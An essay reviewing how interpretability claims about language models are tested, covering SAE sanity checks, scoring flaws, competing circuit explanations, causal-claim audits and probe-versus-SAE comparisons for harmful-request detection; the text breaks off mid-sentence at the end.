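How much a passed test supports an explanation depends on how likely the explanation would be to pass if it were false. Suppose we give an explanation a 50% chance of being true, and a 95% chance of passing a certain test if it is true. If it would also have a 90% chance of passing if false, then passing raises its probability of being true to about 51%. If it would have only a 5% chance of passing if false, passing raises that probability to 95%, even though the explanation, its prediction and the result could be the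 same in both cases.

Mayo would resist describing this as the explanation's probability, because she distinguishes probable claims from well-tested ones. Many physicists considered the Higgs particle's existence probable long before experiments tested it well, around 2012. The distinction is useful in interpretability because a description can seem very plausible to every reader before anyone has tried to refute it.

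Held-out data do not guarantee a severe test either. Mayo describes clinical trials at Duke University in which a model chose cancer patients' treatment by predicting how their tumours would respond. The model had apparently done well in cross-validation, a standard check on data held out from training. But a student had warned that the developers removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When researchers elsewhere used the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Someone could make the same mistake with a circuit by dropping the prompts on which it works badly and reporting its faithfulness on the rest.

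### The demand for falsifiable interpretability

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, especially on striking pictures. One of their cases is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, such as the ears in a photograph that the network recognised as a cat. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps after all the network's parameters were replaced with random ones. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. People like the maps because edges stand out to us, whether or not the network has learned anything.

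Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis about neurons that respond to particular features, such as curves:

- Very weak: these neurons are the foundation of how the network works. Nobody can test this without knowing what "foundation" means.
- Weak: if such selectivity is important, we should find neurons that have it. This could fail, but we might find such neurons even if the network made no use of them.
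- Average: if such selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating the neurons should lower accuracy.
- Strong: ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies instead on directions spread over many neurons, then removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last version is much better because it gives a rival explanation and an experiment for which the two predict different results. Ablation still can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, since a trained network may have come to depend on them. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes of image. The networks mostly performed well without such neurons, and some performed better than networks trained without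 the penalty.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues restated and extended the demand, asking for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if the same mechanism is found across runs and the claim still holds when the inputs shift. It is predictive if researchers can use it to tell which inputs will make the model fail before anyone sees it happen. They think that causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps do, but that many claims about SAE features still fall short. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, and the same intervention can have different effects on similar inputs. Lee and colleagues want researchers to say in advance what would count as success and failure. This is a sensible minimum, but a claim can meet it even when most false claims would pass the same tests.

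### How researchers score automated descriptions

Automated descriptions of SAE latents look well suited to this kind of testing, because each one makes predictions about thousands of passages. A language model acting as judge makes the predictions, and there are three common ways to score them:

- Simulation: the judge predicts how active the latent is at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.
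- Detection: the judge sees several passages and says which of them contain tokens that activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are on tokens that fit the description. In some passages the marks are on tokens that really activate the latent, and in others they aren't.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use the other two methods. They may report balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. Another common score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5 on both.

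The severity of these tests depends heavily on the negative examples. Suppose a latent is active only on words for dogs, but the description says "animals". We test it on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones, one of which mentions a cat. The description correctly predicts the latent's activity on 99 of the 100. If the 50 negative passages are instead about cats and horses, it is right on only 50. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore selects negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones, and finds that these are better at refuting descriptions, which tend to be too broad.

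### Random networks with similar scores

A more basic check is whether the scores fall when there is nothing learned to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and two versions with weights drawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and the other randomised them too. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different input each time.

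They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a version of Llama 3.1 write the descriptions and judge them, and compared the fuzzing scores. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were often similar too. So a high average score by itself isn't evidence enough that an SAE has found something the model learned.

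The result has exceptions. The randomised versions of the smallest models had relatively low scores. In earlier work on one-layer transformers, the scores did distinguish trained models from random ones, and SAEs trained on chess-playing networks found much more meaningful structure than SAEs trained on random networks. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. One latent in a randomised model was active on the word "small", and its automated description referred to adjectives describing size. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and the fuzzing score doesn't reward abstractness.

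Heap and colleagues also offer a reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that a random network may pass on structure from its input. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z is a list of numbers that are mostly zero and D contains the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is a sum of the same few features, with new directions WD. An SAE trained on it may therefore find features that are really there, because many words and topics in language occur rarely. A real network also applies nonlinear functions, but in toy experiments random networks seemed to preserve such structure and sometimes to make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

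This is a good reply to anyone who says that the descriptions must be false, since "Active on the word 'small'" could be true of a latent trained on a random network. But it means accepting that the score is a poor guide to what the model learned in training, which is what most researchers want to know.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).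 They compared these with fully trained SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are their headline results:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of a judge using the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with selected latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing score is higher if transferring latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" changes the model's output to place Paris in Japan without also changing its output about, for example, the language people speak there.

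These numbers are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder has a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85) and at causal editing (about 0.6). Only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder had description scores above 0.7.

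Some tests were easy to pass. At one sparsity level, an SAE with random decoder directions classified text as accurately as a fully trained one, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In this case, good reconstruction did not mean that the SAE had found the right features. They call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

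### Good scores without reading the description

A judge could also score well because the test gives away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. In passages that activate a feature, the site's code marks the tokens with at least 30% of the maximum activation. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on a count that includes weaker activations. As a result, the activating passages average 1.9 marked tokens and the others average 3.6.

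Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the description and the text, counts the marks, and answers "no" if there are as many as the code puts on negative examples. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 small features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule requires the number of marks on negative examples as an input, but a version without that information still beat the language models on another 500 features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

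This shows that judges could do well without using the descriptions, but it doesn't show that they did. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that positive and negative examples had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499 but the Llama judge's score hardly changed, so that judge apparently hadn't relied on the count. A Gemini judge was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a positive example if the example's central token was unmarked. This suggests that it used position as a clue, although those examples may simply have been harder.

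Chen's proposed standard is a practical version of a severe test. A score is evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description and the judge fails to beat that rule when given a shuffled description. Some descriptions do well by this standard. On newly cut passages without the positional clue, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the real descriptions must contain information about the features.

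If a measure fails, the explanations it scored may still be true. If a thermometer always reads 20°C, we should stop using it as evidence about the temperature, but the room may still be at 20°C. The same goes for comparisons between SAEs. Chen did not find that the clues changed the ranking of features, and says that this doesn't show the published rankings are wrong. But it is only weak evidence that they are right, because when Chen planted a clue in real data, the test for harmful reordering failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

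### Dead salmon and explicit alternatives

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 unrelated quantities and accept any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, we should expect about 50 false discoveries.

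In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem and some worse ones. They randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model, and fed it 300 film reviews. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from the activations better than chance. Méloux and colleagues say that correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss because even a random network retains some information about which words it received. That success is misleading only if someone concludes that the network computes sentiment.

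Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should specify a set of questions q about the network, such as "what would the output be if we set this activation to zero?" They should also specify what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how to measure an error D between the network's actual answer and the answer that explanation e gives. The quality of e is then its average error over the questions:

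L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Researchers can't ask every question on every input, so they can only estimate this average. They should report how much the estimate varies across samples, random seeds and choices of method. If even the best explanation has a large error, the kind of explanation may be wrong for this network. If several incompatible explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. The quantity they measure also has to match the claim they make.

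The most practical part is comparison with explicit alternatives. Suppose a classifier predicts sentiment from a trained network with 85% accuracy, and from 20 randomised copies with accuracies between 60% and 72%. If the trained network were no different from the copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of scoring highest. We should also compare its accuracy with the copies' 60–72% rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers can instead randomise a single block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version. Many of these comparisons need few resources, and Méloux and colleagues point out that few other sciences can construct such alternatives so easily.

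Each comparison rules out only its own alternative. A latent that tracks review length could easily beat a randomised network even if it is wrongly described as tracking "positive sentiment". Researchers also choose the questions, and Méloux and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't prevent them from choosing ones that favour a preferred explanation. It only makes the choice visible. They exempt exploratory work, which is reasonable, since a researcher still looking for a hypothesis has nothing to test yet. Their framework also applies to explanations that people defend by their success on practical tasks, because a benchmark result can also be spurious if it isn't compared with an alternative.

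### A test of supposed reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to the popular claim that some SAE latents are reasoning features. Several research groups had found such latents by looking for ones that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. But reasoning text also contains more phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so this method would also select a latent that only detects those phrases.

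The sparsity penalty is a reason to expect SAEs to favour such phrases. Suppose an activation contains a stable cue of size 1 and a hundred other components of size 0.1 that vary with how the reasoning is expressed. Together, the hundred have the same squared length as the cue. In the simplest setting, where these directions are perpendicular and in the dictionary, the penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and the others become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they present as motivation for their experiments and not as a description of how real SAEs train.

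They began with the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they tried to refute the claim that these latents represent reasoning:

1. Take the words that most activate a latent and insert a few of them into ordinary text. A latent that represents reasoning should not become much more active.
2. If the latent passes, ask a language model (Gemini 3 Pro) to guess what it responds to.
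3. Ask the same model to write text that fits the guess but contains no reasoning. This counts against the latent if its activity exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples.
4. Ask the model to paraphrase reasoning that had strongly activated the latent. This counts against the latent if its activity falls below 5% of that maximum.
5. Repeat for up to ten rounds, stopping early after three counterexamples of each kind.

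Inserting words significantly activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the latents that passed and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given".

This is strong evidence against inferring a reasoning feature from a difference in average activity, because a phrase detector would also produce a large difference. It is weaker evidence that none of the latents is related to reasoning, because the criteria are very strict. A latent might help a model to start reasoning and still respond to "Let's break down", because reasoning usually follows that phrase. Repeated attempts to find counterexamples may also succeed against almost any latent. Since none passed, we can't tell from the results whether a genuine reasoning feature would have.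 Running the same procedure on a small network built to contain such a feature could help answer this.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the latents in one model, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They rightly don't treat this as a reliable test of whether a latent represents reasoning, because a large push along any of many directions could damage a model's performance. They limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing activity on two kinds of text. Those 248 claims would be false even if a model reasoned with many latents together, or in a form that no single latent captures.

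## When several explanations pass the same tests

Two rival explanations can pass the same severe test. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory if an incompatible theory fits the evidence equally well. Statisticians have a related concept, identifiability. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. The sum is identifiable but the numbers aren't, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Hearing the sum again would not help, because all the same pairs would still fit. A different kind of evidence, such as the first number minus the second, would leave only one pair.

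*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

A lack of identifiability is easy to confuse with a noisy estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in one model can overlap very little when researchers resample the data. More data might reduce some of this variation, but even infinite data would not make an unidentifiable explanation identifiable.

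### Three accounts of networks that combine shuffles

The clearest dispute of this kind concerns small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five cards. A network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as doing them in turn. For example, swapping the first two cards of ABCDE and then reversing the row gives EDCAB. Reversing first and then swapping gives DECBA, so the order matters. Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements a group and combining them group multiplication. The networks have one hidden layer and learn the task almost perfectly. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first rearrangement to a number that depends on the second, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

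Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, gives each rearrangement a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The simplest interesting one uses the number 1 for rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Another uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network:

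1. looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b;
2. multiplies them in the hidden layer to get the matrix for the combined rearrangement ab;
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal. The total is highest when c equals ab, because everything then cancels and leaves the identity matrix.

The evidence for the algorithm seemed good. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. They also extracted the matrices from the hidden layer, and ablating the parts the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance.

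Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that its neurons check where individual cards go. In the simplest case, a coset is a set such as the 24 rearrangements that move the card in position 1 to position 5. The combined rearrangement belongs to this set exactly when the second input moves that card to position 5 from wherever the first input put it.

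A neuron can test for this by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the position where the first input puts the card and subtracts the value of the position that the second input would move to position 5. If the positions match, the total is 0. If they are positions 2 and 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron is active and lowers the score of every answer that moves the card from 1 to 5. Other neurons cover the cases where the total is negative. Tests for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions are enough to identify the answer.

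Stander and colleagues found numbers that were almost constant within cosets in the great majority of neurons. They also replaced the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value, which keeps the size of negative totals instead of discarding them. This reduced the networks' error even further, as the coset account predicts but the matrix account does not. Apart from the trivial case of 1 and −1, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices.

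Both accounts fit the output scores because the two scores they calculate rise and fall together. With the 4 × 4 matrices, the diagonal total for a candidate c is the number of cards that c and ab send to the same place, minus one. The number of cosets of this kind that contain both c and ab equals the number of such cards. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. No amount of data on the output scores alone would therefore have shown which calculation the network performs.

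*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, offers a third account. They found that both earlier teams had described single neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The missing structure is a small set of points that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement of the cards rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself. For five cards, the points can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

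Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. When the network adds up the neurons' contributions, a candidate answer's score depends only on what remains of it after undoing both inputs, and nothing remains of the right answer. The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs 5 points and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

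Wilson Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, which use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. They trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy, and the matrix account gave no useful bound either, because it doesn't explain the multiplication in the hidden layer. Their own account guaranteed 50.4% on average, with bounds near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The average was 91.7% for the 55% of networks in which they found no departure from the account. Each proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every input.

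These bounds are strong evidence that the third account is right about the networks it fits. They are much weaker evidence against the coset account, because a bound of 0% may only mean that the proof made overly pessimistic assumptions about details the account leaves open. Turning an informal explanation into a program also involves choices that someone else might make better. A high bound doesn't rule out a fourth account that would do as well. Nearly half of the networks still lack a full explanation, although all of them have the properties the first two teams observed.

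The check also weakened some earlier evidence for the coset account. Wilson Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Stander's results therefore did little to confirm the account, even though the interventions could have refuted it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the first two accounts as their example of mutually inconsistent explanations that both seemed valid. Jaburi is also an author of the third account. The observations behind the two conflicting algorithms were compatible. A neuron's response to one of its inputs has the form that the third account requires exactly when it has both of the properties that the earlier teams found. The evidence available in 2023 was not enough to choose between the two algorithms, but further study of the weights removed much of the difficulty.

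### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

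Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning consistent ways to assign logical steps to its neurons. A circuit can have many interpretations because activations are graded. A neuron with activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs can count as OR if we draw the line between 0 and 1, or as AND if we draw it between 1 and 2. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the score used in causal abstraction.

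The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate.

These totals probably exaggerate the number of interesting rivals. A working circuit can still work after someone adds a neuron that contributes nothing, and XOR has only four basic inputs on which an explanation could be wrong. A language model's behaviour is much richer, which should exclude more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but think anyone who believes it doesn't has to show why.

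Makou, Niu and colleagues found many circuits in larger models too, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on continuing a repeated sequence, for example following A B C D … A B C with D. They divided tokens into four bands by how common they are, added a mixed condition, and ran an automatic search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models copy rare tokens by a special mechanism.

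But connections the search had selected for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one member of a class of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests detected the difference in the six models where ablation had confirmed separate mechanisms. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component, so their results don't rule it out.

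Having several explanations is not always harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method and finds that faithfulness scores can favour the one that behaves worse on held-out prompts. So we can't tell whether two circuits work alike from how different they look or how similar their scores are. A better test is to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, as Makou and colleagues did.

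### SAE dictionaries of different sizes

SAEs raise the same problem about features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). The paper compares SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on GPT-2 small, along with two SAEs on a larger model.

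The researchers tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE must have missed some information. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. These latents could replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. To test atomicity, the researchers trained another SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It decomposed the direction for "Einstein" into directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore contain latents that combine simpler directions, even though they capture information that smaller ones miss.

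Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their results are stronger evidence against using SAEs to find such units than against the units' existence. The sparsity penalty favours giving combinations of features their own dictionary entries, so a larger dictionary may contain entries that are of little use for understanding the network.

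### Matching claims to the evidence

How much it matters that several explanations pass the same tests depends on what researchers claim. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence to match claims to experiments. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests, except when someone gets round its safeguards with a "jailbreak".

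| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from the layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
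| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | That change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on others |

Activations might predict refusal perfectly without causing it, for example if an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Intervening on the activations can rule this out. Researchers can test counterfactuals more easily on a network than on a patient because they can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but they still have to say what else they are holding fixed.

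Evidence at the right level may still fit more than one explanation. If patching one set of components changes the refusal rate, patching another set might too. Calling the first set "the refusal mechanism" assumes that no other set has this effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that the precision needed depends on the task. Steering a model may only require identifying the group of directions that together carry a concept, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions.

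They also audited 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supports. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt, then repeated the ratings, and the share of such claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. People reviewed the ratings of about 25 claims used for calibration and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers.

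The result depends heavily on how the raters read a few common words. They treated "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that something can be decoded. Joshi and colleagues even list "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association in their checklist for authors. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The rate is better evidence that researchers lack an agreed vocabulary for the strength of a causal claim.

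Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. For instance, a patching result supports a proposed mechanism only if the patch works through a route that the network normally uses. They found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers. However, the two human coders worked from titles, abstracts and metadata such as the venue and year, which could hardly reveal a section in the main text. A separate audit of 10 papers included searches of the main text and also found no dedicated section, though six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. This audit had only one coder and a hand-picked sample.

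The coders also judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim requires. The number depends on how one settles the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "Validation is not identification", and propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association;
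2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

For the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching activates no parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Researchers know of cases where the first two fail.

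One objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to look for substance, which may be optimistic. Authors could also escape the requirement by avoiding causal language, but then their claims would at least match their evidence better. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers see which rival explanations the experiments haven't excluded, although it can't make an explanation unique.

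### One mechanism or several true explanations?

If two incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing is no reason to believe one over the other. One run of a search algorithm therefore doesn't justify calling its result "the circuit". But researchers may still have established what all the surviving explanations share, such as the core of the copying circuits.

Pluralists reply that several explanations may be true at once because they describe different levels or serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but predict the same motions. This reply works well for some of the cases here. A neuron can both respond to where a card goes and be a combination of matrix entries. A small SAE may be better for sorting texts by broad topic, and a large one for finding mentions of particular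 chemical elements.

It works less well for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour and the method of simplification before they counted. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network might still not care which explanation is right. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the tested cases is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the tests have ruled out explanations that agree on those cases but disagree on new ones. If no possible experiment on the network could separate two explanations, the choice between them matters little, but researchers have usually tried only a few of the possible experiments.

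Several explanations may also pass the same tests because the network has more than one way to do the task. If two attention heads back each other up, researchers may report two different circuits with one head each, but the better explanation includes both heads.

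## Usefulness as a criterion for explanations

Researchers who can't tell which of several explanations is true can still ask which is useful. An explanation might help people detect harmful requests, steer the model's behaviour, debug it or audit it for hidden goals. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by its "actionability", the extent to which its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They think the field lacks good criteria more than it lacks methods.

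The question became urgent in 2025, when SAEs did badly on two practical tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to recognise prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They trained classifiers on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, such as a request to play a character. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a harmful text contained. The researchers tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

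The baseline was a linear probe, which uses a single learned direction in the activations, while the SAE classifiers used only a few latents. A direction of thousands of numbers can easily pick up accidental cues, so the team expected a few latents for relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE latents, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the trouble is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions, instead of the activations, scored only 0.002 lower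 on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a spurious cue in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this cue before the main comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

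*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results on many kinds of datasets. SAE classifiers sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of adding them to a set of standard methods that consistently improved on the set alone. Simple methods could also find accidental cues in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that few earlier studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines, and that most had relied on measures such as reconstruction error. The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority, citing its own negative results along with these and others.

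Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might have done worse than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that people care about harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they can't detect it and linear probes can. The result does count against SAEs as practical tools, as Nanda argues, but Marks is right that it doesn't show whether their latents match the network's own concepts.

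Another participant in the discussion imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which mostly but not entirely matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A latent for this concept would describe the model accurately but would be an imperfect classifier on the benchmark. The participant suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would test an explanation better, because the model's behaviour depends on its own concepts, not the benchmark's labels.

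### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The detection task is to distinguish passages that contain a concept from passages that don't, some of which use a related word in a different sense. The steering task is to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction.

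A language model judges the steered answers. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

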